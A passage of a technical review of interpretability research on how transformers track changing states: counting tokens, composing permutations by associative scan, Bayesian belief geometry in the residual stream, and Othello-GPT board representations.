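A two-layer network could still pass a count forward once. Layer 1 could count everything so far, and layer 2 at the next position could read that count and subtract one. The substitution result is evidence against this too, but it is weaker than it appears from the 96.4% figure, because a passed-on count would change the next token only if one of the two sequences was about to end. Otherwise, the network would produce another response either way.

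### How attention can count in one layer

A single attention layer can work out whether to stop without any earlier count. At a response token, its output is

Σ sᵢvᵢ / Σ sᵢ, with sᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d),

where q is the query at that token, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of the vectors. In a network without position encoding, every demonstration contributes the same s and v, and so does every response. As a simple case, let all the strengths s be equal, and let v be +1 for a demonstration and −1 for a response. With a demonstrations and b responses, the output is

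(a − b) / (a + b).

For three demonstrations, the output is 1/2 after the first response, 1/5 after the second and 0 after the third. The network then only has to produce the end token when the output reaches zero.

Grant and colleagues tested this in a one-layer transformer without position encoding, trained on a simplified task with no start or trigger token. They added the contribution of an extra response or demonstration to the attention sum, as if the text contained one more token. This moved the stopping point as predicted every time.

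The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for each token's value in the vectors entering layer 1 of the two-layer transformers. If one response remains and the experimenter changes the latest response's value from −1 to +1, the sum goes up by two, so the network should produce three more responses. Such edits worked 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the position encoding and the version of the task.

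The lowest of these scores came from transformers with rotary encoding, which can partly avoid counting. In the main task, the last response always comes at twice the trigger's position minus two, so a network that can read positions could use this rule to find the stopping point. With three demonstrations, for example, the trigger is the fifth token and the last response is the eighth. The response tokens in these transformers also attended to earlier responses less than would be expected if the network were adding them all up.

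To break the link between count and position, Grant and colleagues made a version of the task in which each token before the trigger had a 20% chance of being filler that the network should ignore. Two demonstrations might then appear as V D V V D, where V is filler. In transformers trained on this version, edits to a token's value worked 93.5% of the time, up from 80.0%, which suggests that they relied more on adding up values. The transformers still continued as before in 94.9% of cases when the whole vector after layer 1 was replaced. Neither reading positions nor adding up values requires a running count.

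### Counting in deeper models

A model with dozens of layers could carry a count through a short list, so we can't infer from the two-layer result what larger models do. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, recounts even though it has enough layers to carry a count. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how it decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. That decision depends on how many characters it has written since the last line break.

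Attention heads in the first layer estimate the character count at each token by attending to the line break. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the break, and after that its attention spreads over the recent tokens. The division of attention between the two indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. The head counts about four characters for each token and adjusts for unusually long or short ones. Five such heads together account for 93% of the variation in the character count, and heads in the second layer refine the estimate.

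Other models seem to build on counts stored at earlier items. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5 7B lists of up to nine items, such as repeated names of fruit. They copied the vectors for the last few items in one list over those for the first few items in a second list. The next item in the second list then held the first list's total plus one instead of its own position. Small numbers became distinguishable in early layers and larger ones only in deeper layers. A count that moves up a layer with each update would produce this pattern, but so would an associative scan, in which higher layers combine longer stretches of the list.

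The most detailed test is in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026). They ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 24 layers, on two sequences of identical items and copied the vectors of the last eight items from the first into the second, from layer 8 upward. Then they added a few more items and asked for the total. In 10 of 13 cases, the model answered with the first sequence's count plus the added items, even though the text still showed the second sequence. The method was less reliable in two other models, with exact answers in 9 of 20 cases for gemma-4-26b, where they had to copy the vectors of twelve items, and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b.

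Copying the vectors of only the last one, two or four items in gpt-oss-20b had no effect. Dai and Fan conclude that the models recompute the running count from the vectors of the last eight to twelve items rather than taking it from a single item's vector. This falls between incremental tracking and per-position recomputation, since the models use stored counts but don't pass along one finished state.

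The gpt-oss-20b result also shows a weakness of hidden-state substitution. Replacing one vector would have had no effect in that model either, even though its answers depend on counts stored at earlier positions. The case that the two-layer transformers recount therefore depends heavily on the edits to the values of single tokens, which changed the stopping point as expected if the model computes a fresh sum.

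## Shuffled objects: how trained models compose a sequence of swaps

The result of a series of shuffles depends on their order, while a count of tokens does not, so shuffling is a harder test of how a transformer follows a changing situation. Li and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 100 shuffles and then examined how the models worked out the arrangement. The models merged neighbouring shuffles into blocks, and those blocks into larger ones, rather than updating the arrangement one shuffle at a time or working it out in a single step.

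### The task and the models

Each input token stands for one permutation, or rearrangement, of three or five objects. Each digit in a token gives the new place of the object in that position, so 42315 moves the first object to fourth place and the fourth to first, turning ABCDE into DBCAE. If the next token is 12534, the row becomes DBAEC. The model has to give the arrangement after each of the 100 tokens in a sequence.

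Li and colleagues generated a million sequences, trained models on 90% of them and kept the rest for analysis. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer open model already trained on a large collection of ordinary text. They also trained GPT-2 models, Pythia models of other sizes, and models that started from random weights.

### Four candidate algorithms

The researchers first wrote down four algorithms that a transformer might learn. Let aₜ be the permutation at position t, sₜ the arrangement after it, and h(t, l) what position t holds after layer l. At the input, h(t, 0) = aₜ. The objects always start in the same order, so the first permutation determines the first arrangement.

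The sequential algorithm is incremental tracking. Position t keeps its own permutation until the previous arrangement is ready one layer below, and then combines the two:

h(t, l) = h(t−1, l−1) · h(t, l−1) = sₜ₋₁ · aₜ = sₜ, at layer l = t − 1.

The parallel algorithm computes the state at every position within the same small number of layers P, so h(t, l) = sₜ for every t once l reaches P. For three objects, an alternating sum like the one for the cup story can do this. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no fixed number of layers is enough to track five objects through sequences of every length.

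The associative algorithm is the associative scan described earlier. After layer l, position t holds the combined effect of the latest 2ˡ permutations. Once these include the first permutation, their combined effect gives the arrangement sₜ.

The parity-associative algorithm splits the problem in two. Every permutation is even or odd, depending on how many two-object swaps it takes to produce it. A sequence has an odd overall effect if it contains an odd number of odd permutations. Their order doesn't matter for this, so a few early layers can work out the parity at every position by counting. Knowing the parity halves the possible arrangements, from 6 to 3 or from 120 to 60. A scan then works out the rest, which Li and colleagues call the parity complement, κ:

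κ(t, l) = comp(κ(t − 2ˡ⁻¹, l − 1), κ(t, l − 1)).

They leave the operation comp unspecified, because different training runs seem to represent the complement in different ways.

A short example shows the difference between the sequential and associative algorithms. Suppose Mira has objects A, B and C under her three cups. She makes the same three swaps as before, then swaps the left and middle cups again.

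| | Swap 1: left, middle | Swap 2: middle, right | Swap 3: left, right | Swap 4: left, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, after layer 3 | BAC | BCA | ACB | CAB |
| Sequential, after layer 2 | BAC | BCA | ACB | swap 4 |
| Sequential, after layer 1 | BAC | BCA | swap 3 | swap 4 |
| Associative, after layer 2 | BAC | BCA | ACB | CAB |
| Associative, after layer 1 | BAC | BCA | effect of swaps 2 and 3 | effect of swaps 3 and 4 |

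In the associative algorithm, swaps 2 and 3 together move the left-hand object to the right end and shift the other two one place to the left. Swaps 3 and 4 together have the same effect. After layer 1, positions 3 and 4 therefore hold the same content, although the row is ACB at position 3 and CAB at position 4. That content describes a move that can be applied to any starting arrangement. Layer 2 applies the move at position 4 to the arrangement BCA from position 2 and gets CAB, without using the arrangement ACB from position 3.

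### What each algorithm predicts

Li and colleagues tested for these algorithms with probes and a form of activation patching. At each layer, they trained one probe to read the arrangement sₜ from the vector at position t and another to read only its parity. If every update or merge takes one layer, the sequential algorithm has computed 7 of the 100 arrangements after layer 6 and 8 after layer 7, while the associative algorithm has computed 64 and then all 100. Probe accuracy should therefore rise linearly for the sequential algorithm and roughly double with each layer for the associative one.

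The patching method, called prefix patching, starts from two sequences that differ only in their first permutation and so end in different arrangements. The experimenter runs the model on one of them, the corrupted sequence. At a chosen layer, the experimenter overwrites the vectors at positions 1 to t with those from the other, clean sequence, and lets the remaining layers run. The score is

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted),

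where LD is the log-probability of the clean sequence's answer minus that of the corrupted sequence's answer. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer.

Since the sequences are otherwise identical, the score shows how far information about the first permutation has travelled towards the final answer. In a sequence of 64 permutations, the associative algorithm passes this information from position 1 to positions 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, so the prefix that the experimenter has to restore doubles in length with every layer. In the sequential algorithm, the prefix grows by one position per layer.

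| Algorithm | Prefix needed to restore the answer | Probe accuracy from layer to layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One position longer at each layer | Rises in a straight line |
| Parallel | First position only, then the whole sequence after layer P | Reaches 100% after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | Doubles at each layer | Doubles at each layer |
| Parity-associative | Doubles, but restores only about half the effect on average once the parity is fixed | Parity reaches 100% early, and the arrangement's accuracy doubles at each layer |

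### What the models learned

For both three and five objects, the patching results fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative algorithm. The probing results agreed with the patching results in every model. Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential algorithm or of a fully parallel one.

In the parity-associative models, the patching pattern depended on whether the two sequences ended in arrangements of the same parity. When the parities matched, the prefix that had to be restored grew exponentially with depth, as in a scan. When they differed, restoring part of the sequence after about layers 3 to 5 left the answer with the wrong parity, because the models had already computed the parity by then.

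These models also had attention heads that attended almost exclusively to odd permutations, which is necessary for counting them. In a model trained on three objects, two such heads attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones at 90% and 86% of the sequence lengths tested. No head in the associative models did so at more than 6% of lengths. Attention in those models instead formed a rough tree, with higher layers attending to more widely spaced positions.

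The sequential algorithm's absence is unsurprising, because a 12-layer model would run out of layers after about a dozen updates, and the models were trained to give correct answers at all 100 positions. A scan needs only seven layers to cover 100 positions. The parallel algorithm's absence is more informative, because a constant-depth solution exists for three objects and would have worked at every position. The models learned at most the half of that solution that computes parity.

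Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the length they had trained on, and their accuracy fell steeply beyond it. Parity and arrangement failed at the same length in associative models, while in parity-associative models the parity stayed correct at greater lengths than the arrangement. Associative models tended to generalise better to longer sequences and to learn faster. Li and colleagues suspect that the parity-associative models merge complements by a brittle method, perhaps partly memorisation.

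### What decides which algorithm appears

Two models whose training differed only in the order of the data could learn different algorithms. GPT-2 models learned the associative algorithm about as often as the parity-associative one, whether or not they had first been trained on text. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had trained on text first, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference.

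The researchers could also steer which algorithm a model learned by training it on another task first. Models that first learned to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise favoured the associative one. Models that started from random weights always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents where certain permutations tended to occur together. Documents of completely random permutations had no effect.

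Gradually increasing the sequence length during training made no obvious difference to which algorithm a model learned. Of five GPT-2 models trained this way, two learned the associative algorithm and three the parity-associative one. All five handled 25 permutations perfectly after training at that length, but only the associative models could then handle 50. We therefore can't tell from accuracy at a single length which algorithm a model uses. A result about one trained model also may not hold for another with the same design.

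### Between carrying and recomputing

The associative algorithm differs from both incremental tracking and recomputation from the raw inputs. At position 100, for example, the model has the combined effect of permutations 37 to 100 after layer 6. Layer 7 applies this to the arrangement after permutation 36, computed at position 36 in layer 6. That arrangement is from 64 permutations earlier. The model can't use the arrangement after permutation 99 because that isn't ready until layer 7 either.

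Li and colleagues also tested how much the final answer depends on the positions just before the last one by zeroing the vectors in a stretch ending at the second-to-last position. In deeper layers, they could zero longer stretches without changing the answer. A sequential algorithm would need the second-to-last position until the last update. In a scan, the last position already holds the combined effect of the recent permutations, so it no longer needs the vectors at those earlier positions.

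Belinda Li, a lead author, calls this "simulation by associative scan" in MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025). Li and colleagues stress that a model running this algorithm would produce these patterns, but other mechanisms might too, so the experiments don't prove that the models run exactly this algorithm. The attention trees had redundant and crossing branches, and the researchers suspect that several trees overlap. The evidence against one-at-a-time updating is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of merging.

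### Partial knowledge in transformers and recurrent networks

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found another way to tell whether a network merges blocks of swaps or works step by step, which is to examine what it encodes when it can't yet give the full arrangement. A network that works step by step can record only where the coin is, because the coin's old place and the latest swap determine its new place. A network that merges blocks needs more. If one block moves the coin from left to middle, the network needs a record of what the next block does to an object in the middle, and likewise for every other place the coin might have reached.

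Zhang and Li proved a general version of this. Suppose a network sorts permutations into classes and stores only the class. If it can merge any two blocks using only their classes, the classes must be the cosets of a normal subgroup, which combine like a group, as odd and even do. For five objects, parity is the only such partial summary. If the network only has to update its summary one permutation at a time, it can use the right cosets of any subgroup, which include "the coin is in the middle".

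They then trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on sequences of 100 permutations. With four objects, the models tracked the arrangement exactly for only the first few permutations. Later in the sequence, they got the parity right more than 99% of the time but the arrangement only 8.3% of the time, which is the accuracy expected from guessing among the 12 arrangements with the correct parity. Reordering the earlier inputs had little effect on these predictions, as one would expect if the models were only counting odd permutations.

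Recurrent networks of about the same size behaved differently. Zhang and Li trained LSTMs and GRUs on even permutations of five objects. Three GRUs with a higher learning rate barely learned the task. The other six networks, three of each type, went through a stage in which they located two of the objects correctly but did no better than chance among the three possible arrangements of the others. Such partial information is enough for step-by-step updates but not for merging blocks. Zhang and Li then copied a small part of the memory (three or seven dimensions) from one sequence into another. Over the next 50 permutations, 90.0% to 99.9% of the predictions matched the copied locations, updated for the new inputs, which is direct evidence that the network carries a state forward.

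No standard transformer in their survey went through such a stage. By the end of training, five models trained on five objects had learned only the parity, and none of 7,430 checks during their training showed partial learning of the step-by-step kind. One transformer trained on four objects did reach such a stage when the researchers fed its last-layer vector at each position into the first layer at the next position. Two others with the same connections but different random starting weights did not.

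These results are consistent with merging in Li and colleagues' models, but most of the transformers were too shallow for a full scan of 100 permutations. Depth was not the only obstacle, since three 12-layer transformers also failed to track five objects exactly, while Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers but far more parameters, succeeded. Zhang and Li also caution that knowing which classes a network distinguishes doesn't prove which update rule it uses.

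### Training labels and ordinary language

Li and colleagues gave their models the correct arrangement at every token during training, information that ordinary text rarely provides. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) turns the shuffling task into Python sessions that swap variables and reveal their values only occasionally. Transformers learned this version only when the sessions revealed values frequently.

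Transformers need a lot of data even when they are trained with an answer at every token. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained a six-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 5 in sequences of up to 20. It needed about 2 million examples to learn to give each partial sum at the matching input token, but only 1,700 to learn to write the partial sums one after another at the end. They also found that training on one length helped transformers little or not at all with other lengths, while recurrent networks could reuse what they had learned. This may help explain why Li and colleagues' models failed soon after the training length, even though a scan can in principle use the same merging operation at every layer. Enlarging a transformer may not solve the problem. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), larger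 transformers of fixed depth gained much less on long sequences than models that apply the same layers repeatedly.

In a small English-language test in the 2025 conference version of their paper, Li and colleagues trained Pythia models to give the final order of three objects after instructions such as "Swap positions 2 and 3" and "Rotate the last item to the front." They again found that the necessary prefix and the probe accuracy grew roughly exponentially with depth. A pretrained model looked parity-associative and finished computing the arrangement in early layers. A model trained from random weights looked more plainly associative, though the researchers could not tell whether it followed the same algorithm as before. Patching was less precise than in the original task because the instructions differed in length.

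Both models had trained specifically on shuffling, so the test doesn't show what a language model does with a story it reads for the first time. MIT reports that the team expects similar results from larger models after fine-tuning, and plans to study models that haven't been fine-tuned. Other researchers have since found a different method in models of that kind. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave Gemma and Llama models short texts in which two boxes swap contents. The models kept the original pairings of boxes and objects and applied the swap only when answering a question about a box. Oh and Demberg note that this agrees with *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, 2026), which found that models gather the relevant events once the question is known.

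## Predicting a hidden random process: belief updating done in parallel

In the shuffling experiments, the text specifies every change exactly. When the changes are hidden and the text gives only unreliable clues, the best a model can do is assign a probability to each possible state. Small transformers compute nearly the right probabilities. The ones researchers understand best do this by adding up separate contributions from past tokens, even though Bayes' rule updates the probabilities one clue at a time and so seems suited to incremental tracking.

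### A coin that moves unseen

Suppose Mira's coin now moves where nobody can see it. At each step, it has a 70% chance of staying under its cup and a 15% chance of moving to each of the other two. A witness then names a cup. The witness is right 60% of the time and names each wrong cup 20% of the time. The reader sees only the witness's reports.

The hidden random process is a hidden Markov model, which produces visible tokens as its hidden state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the state's current value. The belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer who knows how the process works assigns to the hidden states after reading the tokens so far.

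At first, each cup has a probability of one third. If the witness says "left", the observer multiplies the three probabilities by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the chances of hearing "left" in each case, and rescales them to add up to 1. The belief is now 60% left, 20% middle and 20% right. Then the coin may move, so the probability of "left" becomes

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.48,

and each of the other cups has 0.26. If the witness now says "middle", the observer multiplies by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and gets 0.096, 0.156 and 0.052. Rescaling gives 31.6% left, 51.3% middle and 17.1% right.

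In general, the new belief η′ after token z is

η′ = η T(z) / (η T(z) 1),

where η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities. The matrix T(z) contains the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other one and producing z, and multiplying by 1, a column of ones, adds up the entries.

The calculation is recursive, because the effect of a report depends on the belief before it. The first "left" raises the probability of the left-hand cup by 26.7 percentage points, from 33.3% to 60%. After a long run of "left", each new "left" raises the probability by only 21.8 points, from 60% to 81.8%, and the next hidden move brings it back down to 60%. A network doesn't have to update the belief one report at a time, though, since an associative scan over the matrices would give the same result.

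### A fractal in the residual stream

A belief about three hidden states corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each possible report maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. A sequence of reports repeats this mapping and produces triangles within triangles, so the beliefs an observer can reach often form a fractal.

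In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for this shape in a transformer. They used Mess3, a family of processes that includes the coin example, with a hidden state that stays the same 90% of the time and tokens that match it 85% of the time. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token in sequences of up to ten tokens, then fitted a linear map from its final residual stream to the correct beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, including on held-out data. When they shuffled the pairing of vectors and beliefs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

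However, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that in Mess3, a linear map converts beliefs into next-token probabilities and back. The fractal could therefore be the network's next-token prediction in another form. Shai and colleagues also used a process that repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones.

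Here, too, a linear map could recover the beliefs. Distances between their representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). But the map needed the vectors from all layers together, because no single layer represented the full geometry. This would be surprising if the network stored a finished belief at one layer for the next position to update.

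Neither result shows that the network updates beliefs recursively, since it could recompute each belief from the tokens. Shai and colleagues say they did not test for a Bayesian updating circuit, and their four-layer network has too few layers for ten successive updates. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports belief geometries in recurrent networks as well as transformers, so the geometry alone doesn't show which method a network uses.

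### How attention adds up the evidence

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out the method for small transformers in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They trained single-layer networks on many versions of Mess3. Attention in such a network reads only each earlier token and its position, so it can't use a belief computed there. The networks' final vectors nevertheless closely matched the belief geometry.

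An attention head adds up value vectors, each computed from one position. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore replaced the recursive rule with a sum of separate corrections, which they call constrained belief updating:

r(d) = π + Σₛ [ P(S_d | zₛ) − π ], for s = 1, …, d.

Here π is the belief before any tokens, one third for each cup, and S_d is the hidden state at position d. Each bracket is the change in the belief about S_d that token zₛ would cause if it were the only token known.

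Each correction shrinks with every hidden move. In the coin example, a report of "left" immediately adds 26.7 points to the left-hand cup. This correction falls to 14.7 points after one hidden move and 8.1 after two, because each move multiplies it by 0.55. In general, the factor is 1 − 3m, where m is the chance of moving to any given other cup, and it is an eigenvalue of the matrix that describes the hidden moves.

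| Reports | Exact belief (left, middle, right) | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| left | 60.0%, 20.0%, 20.0% | 60.0%, 20.0%, 20.0% |
| left, middle | 31.6%, 51.3%, 17.1% | 34.7%, 52.7%, 12.7% |
| left, left, left | 78.8%, 10.6%, 10.6% | 82.7%, 8.6%, 8.6% |
| a long run of "left" | 81.8%, 9.1%, 9.1% | 92.6%, 3.7%, 3.7% |

The sum is a good approximation for short or mixed sequences, but it overstates repeated evidence because every "left" adds the same amount no matter how likely the left-hand cup already is. The sum also isn't always a valid set of probabilities. With the settings Shai and colleagues used, two matching tokens would give one state a "probability" of 129%.

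Each correction is a vector that depends on the token's type, multiplied by a number that depends on the token's distance. Attention has the same form, which leads to predictions about a trained network. Attention weights should be multiplied by 1 − 3m for each further step back, whatever the tokens are. The value vectors should point towards the three corners of the belief triangle, one for each token type.

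Piotrowski and colleagues found both patterns. Attention weights must add up to 1 at every position, which gives the first token an unusually large weight at the second position. The networks compensated with a shorter value vector for the first token, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicted the vectors entering the layer, except at the first two positions, where they pointed in the opposite direction from the prediction. The researchers have no explanation for this.

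They then examined the residual stream between attention and the feed-forward part. They plotted the vectors there using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors vary most. The vectors formed a fractal close to that of the constrained sum and visibly different from that of the exact beliefs. This is better evidence than a fitted probe would give, because principal component analysis doesn't use the correct beliefs and so can't fit the data to them. The match was close when tokens were right between 20% and 60% of the time and became gradually worse outside that range. Simplex, the research organisation behind much of this work, also says that the theory fits these vectors well but not perfectly.

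A further prediction is that one attention head is not enough when the coin moves often. If the coin changes cups at every step, a report of "left" is evidence against the left-hand cup one step later and evidence for it two steps later. The factor 1 − 3m is then −0.5, so corrections alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this pattern. One-head networks did learn an incomplete geometry and predicted worse. Two-head networks used one head for even distances and the other for odd ones, with value vectors pointing in opposite directions, and recovered the belief geometry.

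### From the sum to the exact belief

The feed-forward part then moves the approximation towards the exact belief. For the coin, it would have to lower the 92.6% probability to about 81.8% after a long run of "left", and raise the right-hand cup's probability from 12.7% to 17.1% after "left, middle". It can do this at each position separately because older reports have smaller weights, so different histories usually give different sums. Piotrowski and colleagues saw the feed-forward part stretch some regions of the fractal and compress others until the fractal closely resembled the belief geometry, but they did not find a formula for the mapping.

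These networks recompute the belief at each position without using the belief from the previous position. A recurrent network could compute the same sum by keeping a running total, multiplying it by 0.55 at each step and adding the latest correction. So even if a deeper transformer computed this sum, it might still carry some results between positions.

The correction probably never becomes exact. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 four-layer transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had, and the error in the decoded beliefs kept falling. One network trained for ten times longer still. Its error eventually rose and seemed to level off, so the network may have been converging to a representation close, but not identical, to the Bayesian belief.

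### Longer sequences and several processes at once

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* makes the opposite claim about a deeper network. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained a nine-layer transformer on hidden Markov models with five hidden states, beginning each sequence with a description of a new model. They found that the uncertainty of the network's predictions differed from an ideal observer's by an average of 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 observations, the training length, 0.0125 bits on 30 and 0.0288 bits on 50. Because the error grew smoothly past the training length, they concluded that the network had learned a "position-independent recursive algorithm".

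This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Nine layers can't update a belief 20 times in succession, let alone 50. The error at 50 was nearly 400 times the error at 20, but a network that merged observations in blocks or relied mostly on recent ones could also get worse gradually. A variant without attention in its top two layers did well at the training length but failed on longer sequences, with an error of 1.79 bits at 50. The full network evidently needs to gather information from other positions even in its last layers.

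Recurrence didn't guarantee low error on this task. In a comparison of several designs, the error at the training length was 0.024 bits for Mamba, 0.049 for a transformer and 0.411 for an LSTM.

Researchers have also studied how a network stores beliefs about several processes at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent processes. A joint belief about all five would take 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only ten. The trained transformers used about ten, with each belief in its own part of the residual stream.

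*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation for two interacting agents and edited the beliefs one at a time. Inserting a different belief about one agent moved the next-token prediction about 98% of the way to what that belief implied, though some processes could not be steered this way. The edits show that the network uses the belief for its current prediction. Showing that it carries the belief forward would also require seeing later beliefs change as Bayes' rule predicts.

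### Language models given a hidden process

Balcells and colleagues studied the question in six open language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, and the language model had to infer the process from the letters alone. Linear probes recovered the beliefs well, with best R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers edited the beliefs at the last ten positions in late layers, the predictions moved towards those implied by the new beliefs. The researchers leave open whether the belief information beyond the immediate prediction affects later tokens.

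The models' accuracy didn't require a long memory. On four representative processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last 4 to 11 letters.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* that language models use such a window. They computed what several prediction methods would represent at each point in a sequence, then edited Qwen3-1.7B's internal vectors to match. Edits based on a method that combines the last few tokens steered the model more effectively than edits based on one that uses only the latest token or one that recursively updates an estimated belief. They conclude that language models don't carry out optimal, iterative inference.

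But their edits based on the exact belief also steered the model, so the experiment can't fully distinguish between methods that make similar predictions. A fading sum and a fixed window are especially hard to tell apart because old reports have little effect on the sum. In the coin example, a report from eight steps back has less than 1% of its original effect.

Another result fits recomputation better than a carried belief. When the hidden state changed slowly and the tokens were noisy, a probe could already decode the belief from the first three layers. But replacing the model's entire vector at the current position in those layers didn't steer its answer. Later layers probably gathered the evidence again from earlier positions, which the edit had left unchanged.

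There is much less evidence from ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts in a pretrained language model's vectors. Only one group of features passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

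## Othello: how the current board is assembled from the moves

In the board game Othello, unlike in a hidden random process, the network receives every event as input, but each move's effect depends on the discs already on the board. A transformer trained only on lists of moves still computes nearly the whole board at every position in the list. It has too few layers to replay the game one move at a time. The evidence suggests that it starts from the raw moves, adds unfinished versions of the board from earlier positions, and corrects errors from layer to layer.

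### The game and the network

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first. A new disc must go on an empty square and trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. All the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player who can't trap anything passes, and a game has at most 60 moves.

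One square can change colour many times. In the notation used here, letters are rows and numbers are columns. At the start, D4 and E5 are white, and D5 and E4 are black. Suppose Black opens with C4. The white disc on D4 now lies between black discs on C4 and E4, so it turns black. White answers with C3, and D4 turns white again because it lies on the diagonal between white discs on C3 and E5. Black then plays D3, and D4 turns black because it lies between black discs on D3 and D5. The disc has flipped three times although nobody has played on D4. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this flipping with chess, where a piece's place can be determined from the move history.

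In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 8 layers and about 25 million parameters, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move is one token, such as C4, and the network learned only to predict the next token, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its most likely move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. For a version trained without any games that open with C4, the error rate was 0.02% on games it could not have memorised.

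### Mine and yours

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of a vector's entries, got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer of the model. Probes with a small hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong after the model's seventh layer, so the model seemed to encode the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes can read the board accurately if discs are labelled as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Accuracy rose from 90.9% in the lowest layer to 99.6% in the seventh, while linear probes for black and white never got above 75%. Converting "mine" to "black" requires reversing the label on every other move, depending on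 whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do.

The opening above shows how the two kinds of label differ.

| | Start | Black plays C4 | White plays C3 | Black plays D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4, colour | white | black | white | black |
| D4, for the player about to move | yours | yours | yours | yours |
| E5, colour | white | white | white | white |
| E5, for the player about to move | yours | mine | yours | mine |

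D4 flips at every move but keeps the same label. The label on E5 changes at every move, although that disc never flips. A network that updated this board from one move to the next would therefore have to relabel every disc that the move did not flip.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout.

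### Edits to the board and what they leave open

Even if a probe can read the board from the network's internal vectors, the network may not use that board to predict moves. To test this, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the vectors until the probe reported a different colour for one square, then checked whether the predicted moves fitted the new board. The average number of squares that the network wrongly treated as legal or illegal fell from 2.23 without the edit to 0.22 with it. On boards that no legal game can produce, it fell from 1.76 to 0.18.

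With the mine and yours labels, an edit takes a single addition at each layer,

x′ = x + αp,

where x is the residual stream, p is the probe's direction for the new label of a square, and α sets the strength. Nanda and colleagues reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

The edits have to cover several layers. In one example, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, and the next layer changed it back. The change lasted only when they repeated the edit at higher layers. They explain that later layers take in board information that the edit hasn't touched. So the network keeps updating the board from layer to layer, even within a single position.

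These experiments show that the encoded board affects the prediction at the edited position, but not whether it affects later predictions. Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited only the position of the latest move, and Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, did the same when they changed several squares at once, so there was no later position that could attend to the edited vectors. To test whether the model carries the board state forward, one could change the encoded colour of D4 after move 20, let the game continue, and check whether the predictions after move 21 fit the edited board or the real one.

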